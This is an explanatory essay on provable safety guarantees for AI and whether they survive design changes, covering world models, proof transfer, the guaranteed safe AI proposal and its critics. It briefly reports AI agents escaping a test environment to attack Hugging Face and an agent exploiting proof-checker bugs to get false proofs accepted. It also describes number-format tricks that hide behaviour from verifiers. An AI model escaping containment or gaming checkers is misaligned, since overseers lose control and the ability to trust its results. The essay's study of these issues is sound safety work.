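# Provable safety guarantees for AI systems and whether they survive design changes

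## What a proof of safety states and how a design change can undo it

A provable safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the system will never cause certain harms, which its makers must define exactly beforehand. The technique, formal verification, is older than today's AI, and engineers use it on aircraft controllers, microprocessors and compilers. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must always or never do, and prove by mathematical deduction that the system meets it, usually with a computer checking each step. A proof is stronger evidence than testing because it covers every input, while a system that has passed a million tests may still fail the next one.

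A proof also applies to one specific system. AI developers retrain their models, enlarge them, move them to other chips and replace the components around them, and a proof about the old version may not hold for the new one. Researchers dispute whether anyone can prove a useful AI system safe, and even if someone can, there is still the question of how much of the proof holds after the design changes.

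### World model, system and specification

Every safety proof shows that a system meets a specification under a world model, which is the mathematical description of the surroundings that the proof assumes. For example, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee about a car on a straight road in a crosswind, where a neural network reads a noisy position sensor and corrects the car's course. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units, the car never leaves the road. The system is the neural network and the software around it, and the specification is that the car stays on the road. The world model consists of the two limits on wind and sensor error and the equations that turn wind and steering into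 motion. If a gust shifts the wind by more than 1 unit in a time step, the theorem is still true but no longer applies to the car.

A world model for an AI system that deals with people has to cover much more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for powerful AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees. It defines a world model as a function that takes the state of the world and the system's action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The function returns a set because some events can't be given sensible probabilities. For example, designers can list what a person might do without saying how likely each act is, and require the proof to hold for every act on the list.

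A safety proof can be valid even if the world model it relies on is wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They escaped through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access. The developers had tested the environment assuming that the registry only fetched software packages, but the agents could also make it send other kinds of requests. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that a proof based on the developers' understanding of the environment would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

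A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs and time steps, usually by using an invariant. This is a property of the system's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each of these claims concerns one state or one step, so a person or program can establish it from the design without following any run to its end. By induction, the property then holds after every step, so no violation can occur. The proof about the car works in the same way.

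A verifier is the program or procedure that checks whether a proof is valid, and a certificate is the finite piece of evidence it checks, such as a written proof or a list of bounds. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is very hard. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a proof checker can be written by hand in a few hundred lines of code, so people can rely on a proof they could never have found or even read, provided they trust the checker. But a checker can itself contain errors. Kang and Kim list several that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, fixed in its core in 2026 after OpenAI's models helped find them. An OpenAI agent had used one of these errors to get two proofs of "False" accepted, and any other statement can be proved from "False".

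### How much a guarantee promises

The strongest guarantee is that no input or sequence of events that the world model allows leads to a violation. The car theorem is of this kind. A weaker guarantee puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation, such as one in a million per year.

If the world model might be wrong, a proof can only put a lower bound on the probability that the real system keeps to the specification, rather than guarantee it in every case. Dalrymple and colleagues give this bound as (1 − ε)^n, where ε is the maximum chance that the model is wrong at each step and n is the number of steps the proof covers. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. Long-running systems therefore need very accurate world models, however good the proof is.

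Some guarantees hold only in the limit. A procedure may estimate the risk of a violation more accurately as it gets more computing time, approaching the true value, while its error at any point remains unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such procedures below those with a known error after a finite run. In *Liveness*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport discusses a related weakness in promises that something will "eventually" happen. No finite observation can refute such a promise, whereas a promise with a deadline can be checked once the deadline passes. Lamport still finds the weaker kind worth proving, because a program that never finishes will miss any deadline.

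### Sound and complete verifiers, and systems that do nothing

A verifier can typically answer "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never approves a system that breaks the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete. For computer programs in general, the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, though a proof may well exist for a particular program. In practice, safety engineers require soundness and accept some "unknown" answers.

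A system can also satisfy a safety specification by doing nothing useful. Lamport's example is a rule that two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time, which an algorithm obeys if no process ever uses the resource. Leroy notes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that a compiler that always reports an error would meet his definition of a correct compiler, "although useless". Similarly, an AI system that refuses every request meets most lists of forbidden acts. We therefore learn little from a safety proof until someone also measures the accuracy, tasks or speed given up to obtain the guarantee. Designers can write part of the usefulness into the specification, as a minimum that the system must deliver, but this makes the proof harder.

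### A network with two units

A network small enough to check by hand shows what a design change can do. It takes one number x and computes

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Unit A computes ReLU(x), and unit B computes ReLU(x − 1). The world model is that x lies between 0 and 2, and the specification is that y never exceeds 5.

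A simple way to prove this is to calculate the range of each unit from the range of x. Unit A lies between 0 and 2, and unit B between 0 and 1. The output increases with A and decreases with B, so y ≤ 2·2 − 0 = 4. This calculation is the certificate, and anyone can check it. The gap between the bound a proof establishes and the limit the specification allows is called the slack, which here is 1.

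The true maximum is lower than the interval bound. The output is 2x up to x = 1 and x + 1 after that, reaching 3 at x = 2. The interval bound is too high because it combines A = 2 with B = 0, but A is 2 only at x = 2, where B is 1. Specialists call this the dependency problem, and it gets worse in larger networks.

If the weight on unit A rises from 2 to 2 + d, the interval bound becomes 4 + 2d and the true maximum becomes 3 + 2d. The proof therefore still works up to d = 0.5, and the network stays safe up to d = 1.

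| Design | Interval bound on y | True maximum of y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, weight 2 | 4 | 3 | Proof works |
| Weight 2.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 | Proof survives |
| Weight 2.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Proof fails, network still safe |
| Weight 3.2 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Network unsafe |
| Unit A duplicated, weight 2 on each copy | 8 | 7 | Network unsafe |

Interval bounds alone cannot distinguish the weights 2.8 and 3.2, because the verifier returns "unknown" for both. A failed proof is not evidence of danger. Telling the two apart requires either a counterexample (at weight 3.2, x = 2 gives 5.4) or a sharper proof. Cutting the range of x into slices and bounding each one separately sharpens the interval method. With slices of width h, the bound falls to 3 + 2d + h, so at weight 2.8 slices of 0.4 are narrow enough. This requires more computation, and the number of slices grows very quickly with the number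 of network inputs.

Duplicating unit A, by contrast, alters no existing weight. Everything the old certificate established about the single units is still true: each copy of A lies between 0 and 2, and B between 0 and 1. Yet the output now breaks the limit for every x above 4/3. If the designer had also halved the weight on each copy, the network would have computed the same function as before and the old bound would have held. Proving that each part is safe, even when the parts are copies of one another, does not establish that the whole is safe unless the proof also covers how they combine.

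### Kinds of design change

A design change, here, means replacing a component, or altering its size, number or weight, after someone has made the proof. The main kinds are these:

- An engineer replaces a part, such as a sensor, a controller or the language model inside a larger product.
- An engineer alters the size of a part, the number of copies or the weight it carries, as in the example above.
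- The same network runs on other hardware or with another number format.
- Further training shifts many weights at once, usually each by a little.
- The system rewrites its own code or builds its successor, so that the new designer is the old system.

Moving a network to other hardware can invalidate a safety proof. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the number format and even on the order of the additions. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0 in the common 32-bit format and as 1 in the 64-bit format. Suppose we add the term 10·(1 − (2^24 + 1 − 2^24)) to the two-unit network. In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so every proof about y still holds. In the 32-bit format the term adds 10, and the output reaches 13.

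Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built this trick into a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, which reacted to the order of additions, went from 0.11 to 98.11 per cent on a graphics processor when the number of images processed together rose from one to ten. All eight published verifiers that the researchers tested missed the switch that depended on the number format and the best-hidden of those that depended on the order of additions. These verifiers are sound for the network as a mathematical function, but people use a program running on a machine. Such a switch would have to be planted deliberately, so the experiment shows what an attacker could do more than what usually goes wrong. For any network, though,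 bounds that follow the exact precision, rounding and order of additions of one machine can be sound for that machine but need checking again on another.

A system's surroundings can change while its design stays the same. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) addresses changes to both the surroundings and the network in self-driving cars, where engineers find road scenes outside the range the old proof covered and then retrain the network on them.

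### How a proof carries over

Proof transfer means using all or part of a proof made for one design to establish the same property of another. The most convenient case is a theorem that already covers the new design. In the two-unit network, for example, one can prove that y ≤ 5 for every weight w on unit A from 0 to 2.5. A designer can then choose any weight in that range without a new proof, but a theorem like this helps only with changes its author foresaw. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) contains a result of this type for networks that differ from an original only in the last layer, and by no more than a fixed bound.

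Slack can absorb an unforeseen change if someone can bound its effect. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to verify a large image classifier by removing connections and verifying the smaller network that results. If the removal shifts no output by more than τ, then the correct class's lead over any rival, which is the difference between two outputs, shifts by at most 2τ. So if the small network has a proven lead of more than 2τ, the large network also classifies correctly. Cheng and Yan do something similar when the range of inputs grows. In their example, the proven outputs lie between 1 and 8, and the safe ones between −10 and 10. The new inputs lie at most 0.02 from the old ones, and the network magnifies differences by a factor of at most 100, so the outputs can stray by at most 2, to between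 −1 and 10. This is still safe, but with a factor that large, even a small change in the inputs can use up all the slack at the upper limit.

The standard tool for handling replaced parts is the assume-guarantee contract, which states what a component may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. The proof about the whole system then uses only these contracts. When a replacement has its own contract, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the usual test. If the old contract is (A₁, G₁) and the new one is (A₂, G₂), where each letter stands for a set of permitted behaviours, the new part is acceptable if it works in at least the same surroundings (A₂ contains A₁) and guarantees at least as much (G₂ lies within G₁).

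The car in the crosswind has such a contract. For any two successive sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must stay strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues split the safety proof into two parts around this condition. They use a neural network solver to show that the network meets it, and a general theorem prover to show that any controller that meets it keeps the car on the road. After retraining, only the solver has to run again. If the road is windier than the world model allows, the solver's result still holds, but the theorem prover's part must be redone.

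Contracts also work between the layers of a network. Cheng and Yan store a set for each layer that contains every value the layer can produce. After retraining, the old proof still holds if each changed layer maps every value in the previous layer's set to a value in its own set. Each layer can be checked separately, and the checks can run in parallel. On a one-tenth-scale model car, re-proving safety with their methods took as little as 0.16 per cent of the original time.

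In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using contracts so that engineers don't have to re-verify the whole vehicle or drone whenever a learned component changes. They warn that a contract for such a component at first only describes what it should do. Someone still has to show that the component meets the contract, which is the hard part for a large perception model. A contract can also be stricter than safety requires. In the two-unit network, "the part with unit A contributes at most 5" is a workable contract, and a replacement part that computes x² meets it because x² never exceeds 4. Changing the weight to 2.8 breaks the contract because the part can then contribute 5.6, although the network as a whole is still safe.

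Another route is to compare the new design with the old one. The new design refines the old if everything it can do is something the old one could also have done, and it then inherits every specification of behaviour that the old one met. Compilers are the best-developed case, since a compiler replaces a program with machine code that should behave the same way. Leroy proved for his compiler CompCert, with a computer checking the proof, that if the source program cannot crash, every observable behaviour of the machine code is one that the source program allows. He could prove the compiler's 14 passes one by one because a refinement of a refinement also refines the original. Only specifications of observable behaviour carry over. For CompCert, that behaviour is the program's input and output and whether it ends or crashes, so a proven limit on running time would not carry over. Some safe changes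 are also not refinements. Raising the weight on unit A by any amount produces outputs that the old network never gave, so the new network does not refine the old one even if the new weight is safe.

If nothing else works, someone has to redo the proof, though seldom all of it. In one of Cheng and Yan's examples, the old proof relies on an interval bound of 12 for one unit, and a wider input range raises that bound to 12.4. An exact calculation on the first two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still holds. Leroy describes a way to make redoing the proof routine, in which an unproven program produces each translation and a proven validator compares it with the source before anyone uses it. Whether two programs behave alike is undecidable, so the validator must reject some correct translations, and when it does, the compiler reports an error and delivers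 no code.

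## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over it

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using formal verification to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Engineers developed formal verification for systems that can't look for gaps in a proof, but an AGI might well look for them. In 2024 Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, joined Dalrymple and colleagues on a paper proposing a broader programme, which the group calls guaranteed safe AI. Critics objected that the two papers promise far more than anyone can prove. A British research agency that funds the idea has since changed its plans.

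### Why Tegmark and Omohundro think only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary far more capable than the people defending against it, either an AI acting on its own or a person using one. Tests can reveal faults but can't show that none remain, and training a model on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer without ruling it out. A capable enough adversary may find whatever faults or bad behaviour remain. Proof avoids this problem because no amount of intelligence lets anyone do what is provably impossible. Tegmark (2023), in the December talk *Provably Safe AI*, set the aim of making harm impossible according to the laws of physics, since trying to avoid it isn't enough against such an adversary.

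The claim that only proof is sufficient rests on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to this theorem, any statement that is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computer has finitely many states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

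This is right for a machine with a complete description, because one could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or prove that there is none. But the list may be far too long to write. A machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. Knowing that a proof exists is of little use unless the proof is short, so Omohundro wants engineers to design systems for verification from the start. He gives the same answer to people who cite the halting problem, the result that no program can analyse all others. The theorem also takes the axioms as given, and like any world model they may leave something out, such as an overheating chip or a corrupt technician.

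The next premise is that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. People have verified entire systems by hand, such as seL4, a small operating-system core, but only with enormous effort. Finding a proof is a search through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If a program can split a 40-bit proof into two 20-bit halves and find each separately, it has to search 2^20 + 2^20 candidates (about two million) instead of 2^40 (about a trillion). AI was also getting better at guiding the search. Tegmark and Omohundro report that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5 per cent of the theorems in Metamath, a large library of formal mathematics, in 2020, and that a system from Meta proved 82.6 per cent in 2022. AI systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades, and proofs about software take much less effort too, so this premise looks far stronger than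 it did in 2023.

Checking a proof is easy by comparison. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. An untrustworthy AI can write the proof, because a false proof won't pass unless the checker has errors like those in Lean's core.

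A safety proof offers no protection if computers will run programs that lack one, so the proposal includes hardware that runs only proven code. It also includes "provable contracts", rules that a tamper-resistant device checks before a machine acts. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to follow the same global standard.

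Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, whose workings are too messy to verify. They call this part of their plan controversial. Neural networks would discover knowledge and methods, and AI would then rewrite these as ordinary programs with proofs. A language model might write the code directly, or researchers might extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. They expect no loss of performance, since they think a network's advantage lies in learning rather than in running what it has learned. But they cite only one task on which conventional methods do better, low-dimensional interpolation, which is very different from conversation or image generation.

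### The challenge problems

The paper ends with thirteen challenge problems. Six concern tools: automating formal verification and mechanistic interpretability, building test collections for both, and extending verification to programs that handle probabilities and to quantum computers. Five concern physical devices. They call for a theory of provably compliant hardware, sensors with provably valid readings, provable detection of tampering, chips in which an inspection is sure to reveal dangerous flaws, and networks of devices that withstand attack. Another problem is to design institutions whose incentives keep people and companies from harming others. The last is to build useful applications, for which Tegmark and Omohundro make several suggestions:

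- "Mortal" AI stops running after an expiry date, which a clock in the hardware enforces.
- "Geofenced" AI runs only in permitted places.
- "Throttled" AI needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so whoever issues the tokens can limit how much it computes.
- A kill switch uses tokens that expire quickly. If the issuer stops supplying them, every system that depends on them halts.
- Least-privilege guarantees ensure that each program can reach only the information and resources its task requires.
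- Asimov-style laws are general principles of conduct, and the problem is to find out which of them anyone can make precise enough to serve as specifications.

None of these except the Asimov-style laws needs a definition of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about computer security, where it is fairly easy to specify that nobody gets in without valid credentials.

### The definition of guaranteed safe AI

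Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as a combination of four mathematical objects:

- The policy π is the AI system itself. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- The world model m gives the possible consequences of each action, as described earlier.
- The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
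- The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of values, such as an interval.

The system qualifies if the verifier's output lies within a permitted set. Suppose ψ is the probability that a warehouse robot injures someone within a year, and society accepts at most 0.001. The robot qualifies if a sound verifier returns the interval from 0 to 0.0004, but not if it returns 0 to 0.002, even if the true probability is 0.0001.

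Under the definition, the specification should also reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup system to take over if it is, because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, cannot simply be switched off.

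This guarantee covers one policy under one world model, so the proof does not carry over to a new or redesigned AI system, and developers must run the verifier again. Dalrymple and colleagues expect later runs to cost much less because developers can reuse the specifications and verification methods. By contrast, developers would have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with each new system.

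They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are independent of one another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
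| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
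| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Such sampling, aimed first at likely failures |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

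Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. Designers can mix levels within one system, for instance by modelling sensors more rigorously than social effects. But a high-level verifier can't make up for a poor world model. A level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI is safe inside the simulator.

### Proofs about models and events in the world

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names two critiques as the most substantive: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

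Dickson's central objection is that people can prove things only about systems of symbols, not about the physical world. His example is the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it. Developers of self-driving cars have likewise spent heavily on safety without being able to prove that the cars won't crash.

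Omohundro replies that engineers already build safe bridges from models whose limits they know. A proof assistant such as Lean could check that a design follows the engineers' rules, so a buyer wouldn't have to trust the designer. Another commenter objects that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules fail to cover. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and wants the models to cover deeper layers of the machine. For example, a program can flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof about the chip's digital logic doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that stored bits change only when they are written to. Ruling it out requires modelling the electrical layer too, which makes the proof larger.

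The two sides also argued about fundamental physics. Omohundro cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that existing theory already covers everything in ordinary human experience. A commenter offered to bet at high odds that this is wrong, and to concede if physicists broadly agreed with Omohundro. The commenter named no stake or deadline, and the discussion turned to whether physicists could predict the freezing point of water from first principles. The bet would have settled little about safety. One commenter agreed with Omohundro on the physics but still leaned towards the sceptics on verification, because fundamental equations are of little use if nobody can compute their consequences for a large system.

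A proof doesn't always need such a computation, as Omohundro shows with a weight on a spring. The weight's position x, measured from its resting point, obeys m·x″ = −k·x, where m is its mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. It follows that the energy E = ½m·v² + ½k·x², where v is the speed, never changes, so it is an invariant. Since ½m·v² can't be negative, the weight can never be more than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With k = 4 newtons per metre and E = 2 joules, that limit is 1 metre, and proving it doesn't require simulating the motion. A critic doubted that complex cognitive systems made of neural networks have any such simple invariants. Omohundro accepts that their behaviour is hard to predict in detail, but thinks people can impose limits on it and prove that the systems stay within them.

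Dickson also argues that a model of the physical world needs measurements that nobody can make. In 2024 Google researchers finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same resolution would take about a million times as much. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physics alone. Modellers must infer those facts from data and allow for the uncertainty.

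Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. They add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs to predict the results of only the plan it chooses and can correct course along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take.

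The dispute is also about how much certainty is necessary. Martinez Suñe, another commenter, objected that Dickson had described the framework unfairly, since it allows an upper bound on the probability of harm and doesn't require that probability to be zero. Dickson replied that only a guarantee close to 100 per cent would be interesting for the gravest threats, because a single engineered pandemic would be too many. He thought even 50 per cent confidence would require models almost as detailed as those needed for near-certainty.

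### Specifying harm

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm that uses a causal model, a set of equations that can be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility for what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

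Suppose a medical AI prescribes a drug and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.5, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The prescription caused harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. Applying the definition therefore requires someone to choose the utilities and the default, and to model the effect of the other drug. Dalrymple and colleagues write that doing this in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

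Designers can use a measurable proxy for harm, but an AI that plans well may find actions that satisfy the proxy and do harm anyway. Specifying the whole system rather than its parts can help. Nobody can define exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but a rule that a self-driving car must not hit anyone is easier to write down. Dickson doubts that this works for misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone posts it out of context, and the developer of a chatbot can't know where a user will post its answer.

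Human behaviour is also hard to represent in the world model, even if designers only list what people might do and assign no probabilities. If the list contains everything a person could do after reading a message, then any message might lead to harm, and a chatbot can be proved safe only if it never sends one. If the list is shorter, a persuasive AI might get someone to do something that isn't on it. Ammann presents the approach as suited to AI that might be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to deal with directly. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it. The 2024 paper contains no worked example of either.

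DNA synthesis became the test case in this dispute. According to Hatfield-Dodds, proving that a DNA sequence is safe for people would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't yet know what much human genetic material does. Dickson compares the task with a leading 2022 cell simulation, which covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to have its full effect.

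Omohundro answers that under the proposal, a biosafety board would approve sequences and the synthesiser would provably refuse all others. He says he and Tegmark never meant the judgement of which sequences are safe to be automatic. Board approval is much easier to specify than such a judgement, because the machine only checks that each request is on a list of approved sequences or carries the board's cryptographic signature. The proof has to show only that nobody can bypass this check, and it holds whichever AI requests the sequence.

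The papers do make the stronger claim, however. Tegmark and Omohundro write that design software would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". One example in Dalrymple and colleagues is an AI agent that verifies whether the risk of harmful use of any given sequence stays below a set bound. Elsewhere the same paper mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is closer to Omohundro's account. Using an approved list therefore avoids the critics' objection by dropping the stronger claim, which is the part they attacked. It is also less useful, because a researcher with a new sequence must wait for the board's decision. The proof also can't show that the board judged correctly.

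### Large networks, gatekeepers and tools

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program that tests software with random inputs, and he says he likes formal verification. One of his objections to using it for AI safety is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. Omohundro agrees that this is true of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but answers that nobody needs to verify the network. Under his proposal, the AI can compute by any method, but it must supply a proof with each action or design it proposes. A separate program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof and blocks anything that fails. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the AI itself to be uninterpretable.

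The gatekeeper still needs a world model and a specification. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the framework only moves the problem, since someone must show that the world model matches reality. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model makes assumptions explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it applies to threat modelling too and doesn't show that a proof will follow.

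Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making general-purpose AI safe. He doubts that ordinary programs can compete with machine learning on the tasks it does best. He also thinks that limiting AI to being a tool is unstable, because a user can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and passing the answer to a robot. Omohundro replies that an AI that accepts only formal problem statements and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. His reply assumes that people can state their problems formally, which they can do for a sorting program but rarely for a business plan.

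Dickson expects AI to help much more with finding proofs than with world models and specifications, and fears that an AI capable of supplying those would arrive too late. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI were already concerned about time. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) cites a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. Omohundro also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026. AI has passed that level, which supports his view of how much effort proofs will take but doesn't refute Dickson's doubts about world models and specifications.

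In response to these objections, Omohundro described a more limited aim than controlling AGI. He wants to protect software, hardware and cryptography from attacks by AI, using designs that a specified class of adversaries provably can't break.

### The change of course at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the first version of the thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. ARIA planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas where errors have serious consequences. It hoped that this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* later announced a change of plan. Ammann, who now directs the programme, described the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, in May 2026. The programme runs until the end of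 2027.

AI had advanced faster than predicted in the first thesis. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning branch and moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

The planned tools would let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. A shared database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and adding a fact would not require rechecking everything. If two agents made conflicting changes, the database would identify the constraint those changes violated. Tools like these could quickly show engineers which parts of a proof a design change has broken, though someone would still have to repair them.

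The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed to prove a system correct has grown too fast with the system's size, but she expects AI to change that. Applications in energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve.

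ARIA's decision is little evidence about whether anyone can prove a general-purpose AI safe. Ammann attributes it to the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not to a failed attempt at a proof, and spending more on proof tools is a further bet on formal methods. But the programme has begun where specifications are easiest to write, and the success she cites came from another programme and involved components built for verification. Even critics see promise in verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports it, and a commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who dismissed most of the proposals made an exception for software security.

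The new thesis also qualifies the premise that nobody needs to trust the AI that writes a proof. Ammann wants to use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but says that how much they can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A proof checker catches an invalid step, whoever wrote it, but can't detect that a specification omits an important harm or that a world model misdescribes a power grid. In Ammann's plan, AI agents help write both. As machines write more of the proofs, she expects specifications and world models to become the main things people have to trust. The programme funds research on helping people audit both.

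Another open problem in the thesis, which Dickson had raised, is how to know that a proof describes the machine in front of you. A DNA synthesiser may contain a hidden defect or a part that the proof leaves out, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will need intensive and continuous inspection. Omohundro would rely on secure hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, and on verifiable records of where each component came from. Ammann lists confidential computing, supply-chain security and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone demonstrate a fact without revealing the data behind it, but says that all of them need further work. Until such methods exist, a company could replace the model behind an online service, and its customers might not know that their proof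 applied only to the old one.

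## Theorems that no checker can approve every safe program

Several researchers have argued that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee the safety of a sufficiently general AI. Their arguments build on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936. Omohundro answers that engineers should design systems to be verifiable from the start. That works only if the theorems don't rule out such systems.

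### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program is text, so one program can take another as its input. Suppose a program D could tell, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If D outputs "stops", G loops forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so D is wrong. This argument applies to any D, so no program can solve the halting problem.

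If a program stops, anyone can confirm that by running it until it does. But no procedure can confirm that a program runs forever in every case where it does. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the program. Either the program would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never will, and this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

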